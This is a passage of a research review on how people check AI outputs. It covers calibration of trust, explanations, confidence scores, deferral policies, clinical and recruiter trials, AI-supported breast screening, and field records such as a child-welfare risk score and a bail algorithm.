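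The reliance loss is 80 − 77 = 3 answers, and the discrimination loss is 77 − 65 = 12. Guo and colleagues divide each by the 18 available, which gives 17% and 67%. Persuading this reviewer to trust the AI slightly less could recover at most 3 answers. Recovering the other 12 would require the reviewer to tell the groups apart.

The two losses correspond roughly to the threshold and d' in the signal detection model. The distinction matters because much advice on calibration is about the overall level of trust, which may not be the main problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

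### Explanations mostly raise acceptance

Delegation Risk lists four ways to calibrate human trust: give feedback on when the AI is right or wrong, show its confidence, explain its reasoning, and compare it with a human or some other baseline. It gives no evidence for any of them. Researchers have studied explanations extensively, with disappointing results.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets, including the LSAT experiment. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

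A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found the same thing with a slightly better outcome. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, they missed about 60% of the wrong advice. The explanations made people follow advice more often but showed no sign of helping them tell good advice from bad.

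The type of explanation can make this trade-off steeper. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples helped people switch to the AI's answer when it was right more than explanations listing the features behind its decision did. But compared with no explanation, explanations with examples made people worse at keeping their own right answer when the AI was wrong. Both estimates were imprecise. The loss in self-reliance, for instance, could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%.

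An explanation that raises acceptance equally for good and bad output can improve accuracy while increasing harm. Suppose it makes the engineer 3 percentage points more likely to approve any release, and 5% of releases are buggy. In every 100 releases, the engineer correctly approves almost 3 more and wrongly approves 0.15 more, so accuracy improves. But the extra missed bugs cost $30 per release on average, while the avoided delays save only about $14. The explanation would still appear successful in an experiment that scores every error equally.

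One reason explanations don't help people find errors may be that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without closely checking its accuracy or logic, according to earlier findings cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). An AI that produces a wrong answer can usually produce a plausible argument for it. Evidence that people can check for themselves may work differently. In the study of trust and language models, people who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is only a correlation, and the quotation suggests that distrust led to the checking, not the reverse.

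Explanations sometimes help. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that they rarely let people with an AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone, but it reports that some studies found a benefit, while many found that explanations made reliance worse. The two meta-analyses also differ. The first found no significant effect of explanations on how well people did with an AI. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from the AI when it explained itself, but this compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants. It also measured the gain against people working alone, and simply following a good AI more often would produce such a gain.

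### Feedback and confidence scores

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people both accuracy feedback and the AI's confidence. In their first experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could look things up. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. After each judgement, participants saw the right answer next to the AI's and their own. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another $20.

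People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%. But they would have done better to copy it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

Feedback after every answer was therefore not enough to make people use the AI well. The experiment can't show that feedback was useless, because everyone received it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people with rewards and feedback overrode about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as people without them. The results may differ because each puzzle had a single trap, which people could learn to look for, whereas learning one Wikipedia fact is little help in judging the next.

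Telling people the AI's overall accuracy may help, but the evidence conflicts. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people did best when they saw the AI's accuracy next to its answer. However, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that following it was a safe strategy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. After explanations were added, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done far better by copying it.

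The clearest evidence on confidence scores comes from Agarwal and colleagues' second experiment, in which 2,000 participants each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. Showing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A simpler version with three levels, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did just as well at 72.5%. None of the arrangements showed the AI's answer without some indication of its confidence, so the gain may come from the answer alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of displaying confidence.

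Confidence scores also affect how long people spend checking. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI reported certainty than when it gave a probability of 50%. That is sensible if the scores are accurate, but if they aren't, the AI's most confident mistakes will get the least scrutiny. The researchers could correct GPT-4o's scores against tens of thousands of statements with known answers, but few organisations have comparable data for their own work.

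### Trust in one's own judgement

People in the puzzle experiments seemed to trust the chatbot too much, but participants in the fact-checking experiments relied on the AI too little. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' judgements with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. They found that participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's probability but far too much to their own opinion. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

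The researchers then estimated how much correcting each mistake would improve accuracy. Ideal reasoning would have raised it by 2.2 percentage points, correcting only the overconfidence by 1.7, and correcting only the underweighting of the AI by 0.1. Increasing these people's trust in the AI would therefore have barely improved their accuracy, even though they gave its good advice too little weight.

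This is a good argument for the fourth item on Gooen's list, comparison with a baseline, provided that the comparison includes the reviewer's own record. An engineer who learns that the AI is right 95% of the time may still overrule it too often if they believe their own accuracy is 99%. None of these experiments tested such a comparison directly. The right correction may also depend on the reviewer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists did give the AI's predictions too little weight.

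### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to improve reliance is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept the AI's suggestion. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), such measures reduce overreliance on the AI but increase underreliance. In this report's terms, they lower the miss rate and raise the false rejection rate.

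Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes and the fault rate. For the code deployer, each percentage point off the miss rate saves $10 per release, and each point added to the false rejection rate costs $4.75. A measure that lowered the miss rate by 10 points and raised the false rejection rate by 10 would save about $52 per release. If the fault rate were 1%, the same measure would lose about $30 per release.

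It's also uncertain whether people benefit from answering before they see the AI's prediction. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others answered first and then revised their answer after seeing it. The original researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either type of error. Guo and colleagues doubt that the groups really were alike, because their best achievable scores differed.

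Answering first may also make people stick to a wrong answer. In the study where people learned that the AI was about 76% accurate, when the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence they had reported before seeing its answer cut their odds of switching by about 42%. The fact-checkers were often wrong even when they were certain, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they should keep their answer.

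The extra time needed depends on the task. A radiologist who decides whether a scan shows bleeding before looking at the AI's opinion does little more than read the scan. But an engineer who has to write the program before seeing the AI's version has done the whole job, and the organisation might as well have chosen full replacement. For open-ended work, the engineer could save time by writing down only what the code must do and how to test it before reading the AI's version. The participants who missed the ignored refunds in the coding-agent study might have caught them this way.

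### Automate, assist or hand over

Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to decide which cases should go to a person at all. Unlike the learning-to-defer systems, their method allows for the way people respond to the AI's confidence:

1. Adjust the AI's probabilities until they are accurate. If the AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, following it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
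2. Show people these probabilities and record how often they are right at each one. Call this V(x).
3. Let the AI decide wherever following it is more accurate than V(x), and give the remaining cases to people.

In the first experiment, this meant letting the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The second experiment tested the resulting policy against four others. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

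| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI, every statement | 73.3% | None |
| Person, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person, with one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

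A person with the final say on every statement was slightly less accurate than the AI alone and took 45 seconds per statement. Having people decide only the statements the AI was unsure about gave the best accuracy with less than half the labour. The AI's probability gives people little information when the AI is unsure, and showing it to them on those statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

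The best policy prevented 1.6 errors per 100 statements compared with the AI alone, and took about 33 minutes of human time. That is about 21 minutes per error prevented, which would be worthwhile for a misdiagnosis but not for a trivia question.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI's cases were selected. This was nearly true in the experiment, and the predictions for all five policies came within about 2 percentage points of the results. The largest prediction error was for people who didn't see the AI's probability. They did better than predicted, which the researchers think is because statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for people too. The method also counts every error equally. A firm could replace accuracy with expected harm, but it would need to measure V again for its own reviewers and tasks.

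Human review adds less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. The new model was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, with a quarter more errors than the model makes alone. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Some of the model's apparent errors may also reflect flaws in the official answers, which were wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 cases the researchers checked.

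### When the reviewer has nothing to add

Calibration can only help a reviewer who has some information about which outputs are wrong. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer knows this but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer who calibrates their reliance to the AI's accuracy will overrule it 5% of the time, more or less at random. They will correct 5% of its errors but change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the error rate will nearly double, from 5% to 9.5%.

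This reviewer would do best to accept everything, or to block everything if wrong approvals did enough harm. The organisation could do either without paying for a reviewer. Feedback on the AI's overall accuracy would not help the reviewer do better, because the reviewer already knows it. On Guo and colleagues' measures, the best achievable score is no higher than the baseline, so better judgement could not improve the result. The hotel-review experiment came close to this, since even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from the participants' opinions.

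*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a more general limit on fixed rules that take a probability from a person and another from an AI, both accurate on average, and turn them into a yes or no. A rule is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two, whatever the situation. Every reliable rule essentially always follows the person or essentially always follows the AI. Any rule that really combines the two probabilities will sometimes do worse than both the person and the AI, unless the designer knows more about how their errors are related.

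The theorem does allow for a reviewer who steps in only for obvious errors and leaves nearly every decision to the other party. An error isn't obvious in this sense just because the reviewer is very confident about it, which fits the poor record of the fact-checkers who were certain.

Reviewers are more useful when they know something that the AI doesn't. The fact-checkers could search the web while GPT-4o could not, which probably helps explain why they beat it on the statements it was unsure about. In the radiology study, radiologists did better on average when they were given patient information that the AI lacked, but not when they were given the AI's predictions. Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that developers could train an AI to focus on information that people don't already use. This might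 make the AI less accurate on its own but more useful to its reviewer.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers have the information they need to tell faulty AI outputs from sound ones by giving them real outputs, some already known to be faulty. If the reviewers reject both kinds at about the same rate, they need better evidence or a different job, and training them to trust the AI correctly would waste money.

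## Trials with doctors, recruiters and other professionals

In several controlled studies, radiologists and recruiters doing their own kind of work accepted wrong AI output, overruled correct output, or did both, even though practising professionals should be better reviewers than most participants in the experiments so far. The most encouraging results come from breast screening in Sweden, where an AI took over part of the radiologists' work.

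### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for three levels of experience. The last column is an estimate of overall accuracy on those 40 mammograms.

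| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

If every wrong final rating counts as a miss, the miss rate was about 80% for the least experienced radiologists and 55% for the most experienced. The false rejection rate was 18–20% in all three groups. Accepting every suggestion from the simulated AI would have given the right rating 70% of the time, and only the most experienced group did as well.

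As in the puzzle experiments, false rejections would matter more than misses if the AI were more accurate. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, very experienced radiologists with the same two error rates would correct about 2 of the 5 errors in every 100 ratings but wrongly change about 17 of the 95 correct ones. Some of those changes might do no harm, since two neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment.

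A fault rate of 30% is also much higher than a hospital would probably accept, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. The radiologists read no mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how often they err on their own, and they might have misread some of the same mammograms anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, shows why that comparison matters. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. On 10 of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the rate fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers it stayed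 at 63%, so the false alarms had no visible effect on them. Without the unaided readings, the 37% of readings in which they didn't call these scans unremarkable would have looked like automation bias. But each group had only three readers, and false alarms on half of the scans is again a high rate.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report from AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked readers' eyes as they examined mammograms with AI. When the AI wrongly called a mammogram negative, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Readers may therefore have missed some cancers because they hardly examined them, and a warning to be more sceptical of the AI's verdict wouldn't necessarily make them look in the right place.

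### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The radiologists in the previous experiments trusted the AI too much. Those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave it too little weight, but it still sometimes misled them.

In the experiment, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and estimates the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The researchers added no errors to its predictions, so any errors were the AI's own. They judged the radiologists and the AI against the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists. This is a reasonable standard, but the specialists could also be wrong.

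The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so replacing it with a radiologist picked at random from the experiment would lower accuracy about four times out of five. Accuracy here means the chance of giving a higher probability of the condition to a random X-ray with it than to a random X-ray without it. The AI scored 85%, and an ideal combination of its opinion and a radiologist's would have scored 88%.

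The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer, but their average accuracy didn't change. The predictions helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. The formula that best fits their behaviour is roughly:

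New log-odds = 0.26 × (AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the ideal weight, but they also counted the part of its evidence that they had already used.

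Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of a condition at 60%. The AI puts it at 30%, in a population where 15% of patients have the condition. Taken alone, the AI's figure is a reason to suspect the condition, because it is twice the average, so the formula raises the radiologist's estimate to 64%. But if the AI based its lower figure on the same shadow, the radiologist should probably have lowered the estimate.

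Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who ignored this overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the right direction without going too far, and seeing the prediction brought estimates 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they would move in the right direction but could go too far, and estimates ended up 3.2 points further away, so the gains and losses nearly cancel across all readings.

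Giving some of the radiologists the chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy had no significant effect on the results. Training might help, but the experiment didn't test any beyond the introduction that everyone received, which included 50 example cases with the AI's output.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the researchers then calculated who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

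This is a strong argument against approval review in this setting, because the radiologist's time costs the same whether or not the AI helps. But the exact shares depend on an old AI and on the assumption that people work as well when they get only the AI's harder cases. The fact-checking calculation in the last section relies on the same assumption. The experiment doesn't provide a miss rate or a false rejection rate, because the AI gave probabilities rather than verdicts that the radiologists could approve or reject.

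### Recruiters who took longer with a worse AI

In the contract model, a better AI weakens the incentive to check it. Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, hired at their usual rates. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview based on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

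Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one of three AIs. One gave the right answer almost every time because it looked the answer up. The other two were real prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, and they were right about 85% and 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and they practised with it on eight applications, learning the right answer after each. The table covers the next 32 applications. It adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the results of the group without an AI.

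| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiter's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They didn't click on significantly more sections of the application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those without any AI, so the worse AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them lazy.

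The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in accuracy was about one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second scale, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the worse AI's advantage was borderline significant. Recruiters with the 85% AI did about two points better than those without one, although that difference could also be chance. Dell'Acqua's results therefore don't show what a popular book by Ethan Mollick says they do, that recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Collins (2024) quotes the book's claim in *Human-AI collaboration*.

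Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate AI. That might be true if a person has to make every decision, but the firm would have done better still by automatically following the AI that was 85% accurate. Replacing that AI with a human would have raised the error rate from 15% to 28%, and letting a recruiter make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation raised it to about 26%.

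The recruiters' accuracy and the share of recommendations they followed give a rough estimate of both error rates. With the 85% AI, the miss rate was about 48% and the false rejection rate about 22%. In every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its 85 right answers. With the 75% AI, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 31%. The 5% is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time, and small inaccuracies in the published averages would change it a lot. The comparison still suggests that recruiters who expected more errors caught more of them but also rejected more good advice.

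The fault rates were fairly realistic because they came from working algorithms. The stakes were less realistic, since recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy but had no continuing relationship with the people they selected and would never learn how any of them performed.

### Doctors with a language model

CheXpert and the recruiters' algorithms each do one narrow task. A language model can discuss a case and give reasons, which might help a doctor find its mistakes or make them more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

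An early trial found that doctors gained little from a language model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial, in which researchers gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

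This implies that replacing the model with a doctor would have made the reasoning worse, at least for written cases where somebody had already gathered the relevant facts. The trial can't provide a miss rate, because the doctors used the model as they liked instead of approving or rejecting a fixed set of answers. The results are also dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and current models are much more capable.

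Doctors who have learned about the weaknesses of language models might use them better. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial on this question using GPT-4o. The trial ran in summer 2025 with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. One group received error-free advice and the other advice with errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* stresses that using the model was voluntary.

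This design can measure how much damage the wrong advice does, and because the doctors chose whether to use the model, it is closer to hospital practice than an experiment in which everyone must look at the AI's answer. But neither group worked without the model, so a lower score in the group with errors would not show that those doctors would do better alone, since in normal use the model would also give them some good advice that they needed. The trial is also a poor guide to how often a model misleads doctors in practice, because the researchers chose the errors.

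Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by the same team, used ChatGPT-5.1 and had 72 AI-trained physicians each assess six cases. All of them received the model's recommendations, and one group also saw information about the model's overall accuracy and a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case. The trial therefore uses professionals to test two of the remedies from the calibration experiments. Like the earlier trial, it had no group working without the model.

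Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised study of an assistant that listened and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It too reports a sign of over-reliance. Advice at this stage could affect which questions the doctor asks, and therefore what evidence is available later to check the advice.

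### Breast screening with fewer human readings

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, an AI replaced some human readings of screening mammograms, which is the reverse of replacing an AI component with a human. Normally, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

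Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements (HealthDay, 2026). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

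| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | About 5.0 | About 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | About 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 100% | 56% |

The figures for sensitivity with two radiologists and for specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears) come from epocrates, a medical reference service. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports the 44% cut in workload and a 29% rise in cancers detected, both from earlier analyses of the trial. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others. If 1.76 interval cancers are the 26.2% that screening missed, screening must have found about 5.0. A 29% rise brings that to 6.4, which is 80% of 7.95.

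In the trial, AI-supported reading was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. ecancer, a cancer news site, reports a 12% reduction, which is about 82 women compared with 93 and could easily be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Finding more cancers doesn't always reduce harm, since some would never have made the woman ill. But ecancer also reports that fewer women in the AI group had aggressive or advanced cancers in the following two years, which is better evidence of a benefit.

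The workload result is easier to interpret. With two readings per woman, 1,000 women need 2,000 readings. The AI cut that by 44%, or roughly 880 readings, without increasing false alarms.

The cancers and the AI's mistakes in MASAI were real and occurred at their natural rate, unlike the errors planted in the laboratory. Most reader studies have very different rates. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, half the women whose mammograms were read had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in MASAI.

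MASAI had a human-only arm but no AI-only one. It therefore shows that an AI with one or two radiologists can match or beat two radiologists, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI, which an organisation needs to know before adding a human reviewer. The sensitivity figures are also for the AI and radiologists combined, so they don't show how often a single radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had given a low score, or whether radiologists would still read as well unaided after years of working with the AI.

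### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies by what they could measure.

| Study | People without AI | AI alone | AI's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | No separate arm, 70% right by design | Planted, 30% of suggestions |
| Aneurysm study | Yes | No | False alarms on half the scans |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The AI's own |
| Dell'Acqua | Yes | Yes, from known accuracy | The algorithms' own, 15% or 25% |
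| 2024 trial with GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | The model's own |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | No | No separate arm | Planted |
| MASAI | Yes, two readers | No | The AI's own, in real screening |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured what happens overall. Both results can hold for the same radiologists. Suppose an AI wrongly clears 10% of cancers, and a radiologist misses 61% of those, as in the eye-tracking study, but only 10% of the rest. Together they would miss about 15% of cancers, well below the 26% that two radiologists missed in MASAI. In this example, the AI prevents enough of the radiologist's errors to outweigh the AI errors that the radiologist fails to catch.

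The way MASAI divided the work probably also helped. It used the AI to decide which mammograms warranted a second reader, so radiologists spent less time on low-risk ones. In the studies with disappointing results, one person made every decision while able to see the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation also favours dividing the cases, and the fact-checking experiment in the last section tested a division and found a gain. The meta-analysis of human-AI teams found that people with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but it mostly covers teams that did not divide the cases. MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks on the mammograms only together, so its results support the combination. Crediting the division for the better detection is still conjecture, because the marks alone might have produced it.

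An independent first reading is a less convincing explanation for the success of MASAI, because its radiologists had the AI's marks to help them. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers report the same general pattern of results across the versions. They didn't randomly assign radiologists to the different reading orders, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it gives little reason to expect that answering first would stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice.

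Experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions in the mammogram and aneurysm studies, but in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately did gain more. The findings on experience are compatible if experienced people resist an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. For example, recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained 11 percentage points from the almost perfect AI, while the less experienced gained 17. With the 75% AI, the experienced recruiters gained 3 points and the others less than 1, though these estimates are imprecise.

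None of the studies could assign experience at random, so something else about experienced professionals might explain the differences.

It is harder to explain why radiologists trusted the AI too much in one experiment and gave it too little weight in another. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a definite rating from the AI after 10 correct ones in a row, whereas Agarwal and colleagues showed them probabilities. Radiologists may adopt a definite answer more readily without thinking, and seeing the AI start with a perfect record may make them trust it more than reading a summary of its accuracy would. Neither experiment varied these features, so an organisation would have to test both ratings and probabilities to learn how its own reviewers react to them.

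## Records from AI systems in use

Records from systems in use show how people check an AI when that is their ordinary job and their mistakes have consequences. These records usually lack random assignment, so a difference between two groups of cases may come from the cases, the people or the time of year. The conclusions they can support depend on what varied by accident, such as a software fault, a court's rota, or the month a clinic started using an AI.

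### A risk score with a fault in it

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

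For a time, a software fault fed the model wrong inputs, mainly by replacing entries in the records with zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated scores, using data on 11,802 referrals. Workers investigated 66% of the referrals with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The miss rate was therefore 57% if every investigation of a wrongly flagged family counts as a miss. This overstates how often workers followed the flag, because they investigated about 45% of all referrals anyway.

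Workers did better when the fault made a score too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families who should have scored higher and 15% of the other investigated families. Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

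The workers had information that the model lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct entries. The fault therefore had little to do with the workers' blind spots, which is close to the best case for a reviewer. They would probably have caught fewer errors if the records had been wrong, for example because a family had just moved from another county. They had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues can't tell whether people hired later would do as well.

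Assigning wrong scores to families at random would be unethical, so the comparison depends on which cases the fault affected. The fault could only erase entries for families who had some, and calls about those families may have sounded more worrying. The recalculated scores also used some details that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation turned up details that raised the recalculated score, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these later changes to matter less than the fault.

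The study doesn't show whether the workers' overrides reduced harm overall. After the tool came into use, the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, but this figure excludes children whose referrals weren't investigated.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the net effect of judges overriding an algorithm. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge decides. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The outcome they measured was misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

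The records can't show what detained defendants would have done if the judge had released them. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants more or less at random within a shift:

1. For defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among those the judge released.
2. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had gone free, which is what an algorithm with that cutoff would have produced.
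3. They repeated this for many cutoffs, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff that released the same share of defendants. A judge who is simply more lenient doesn't look worse on this comparison.

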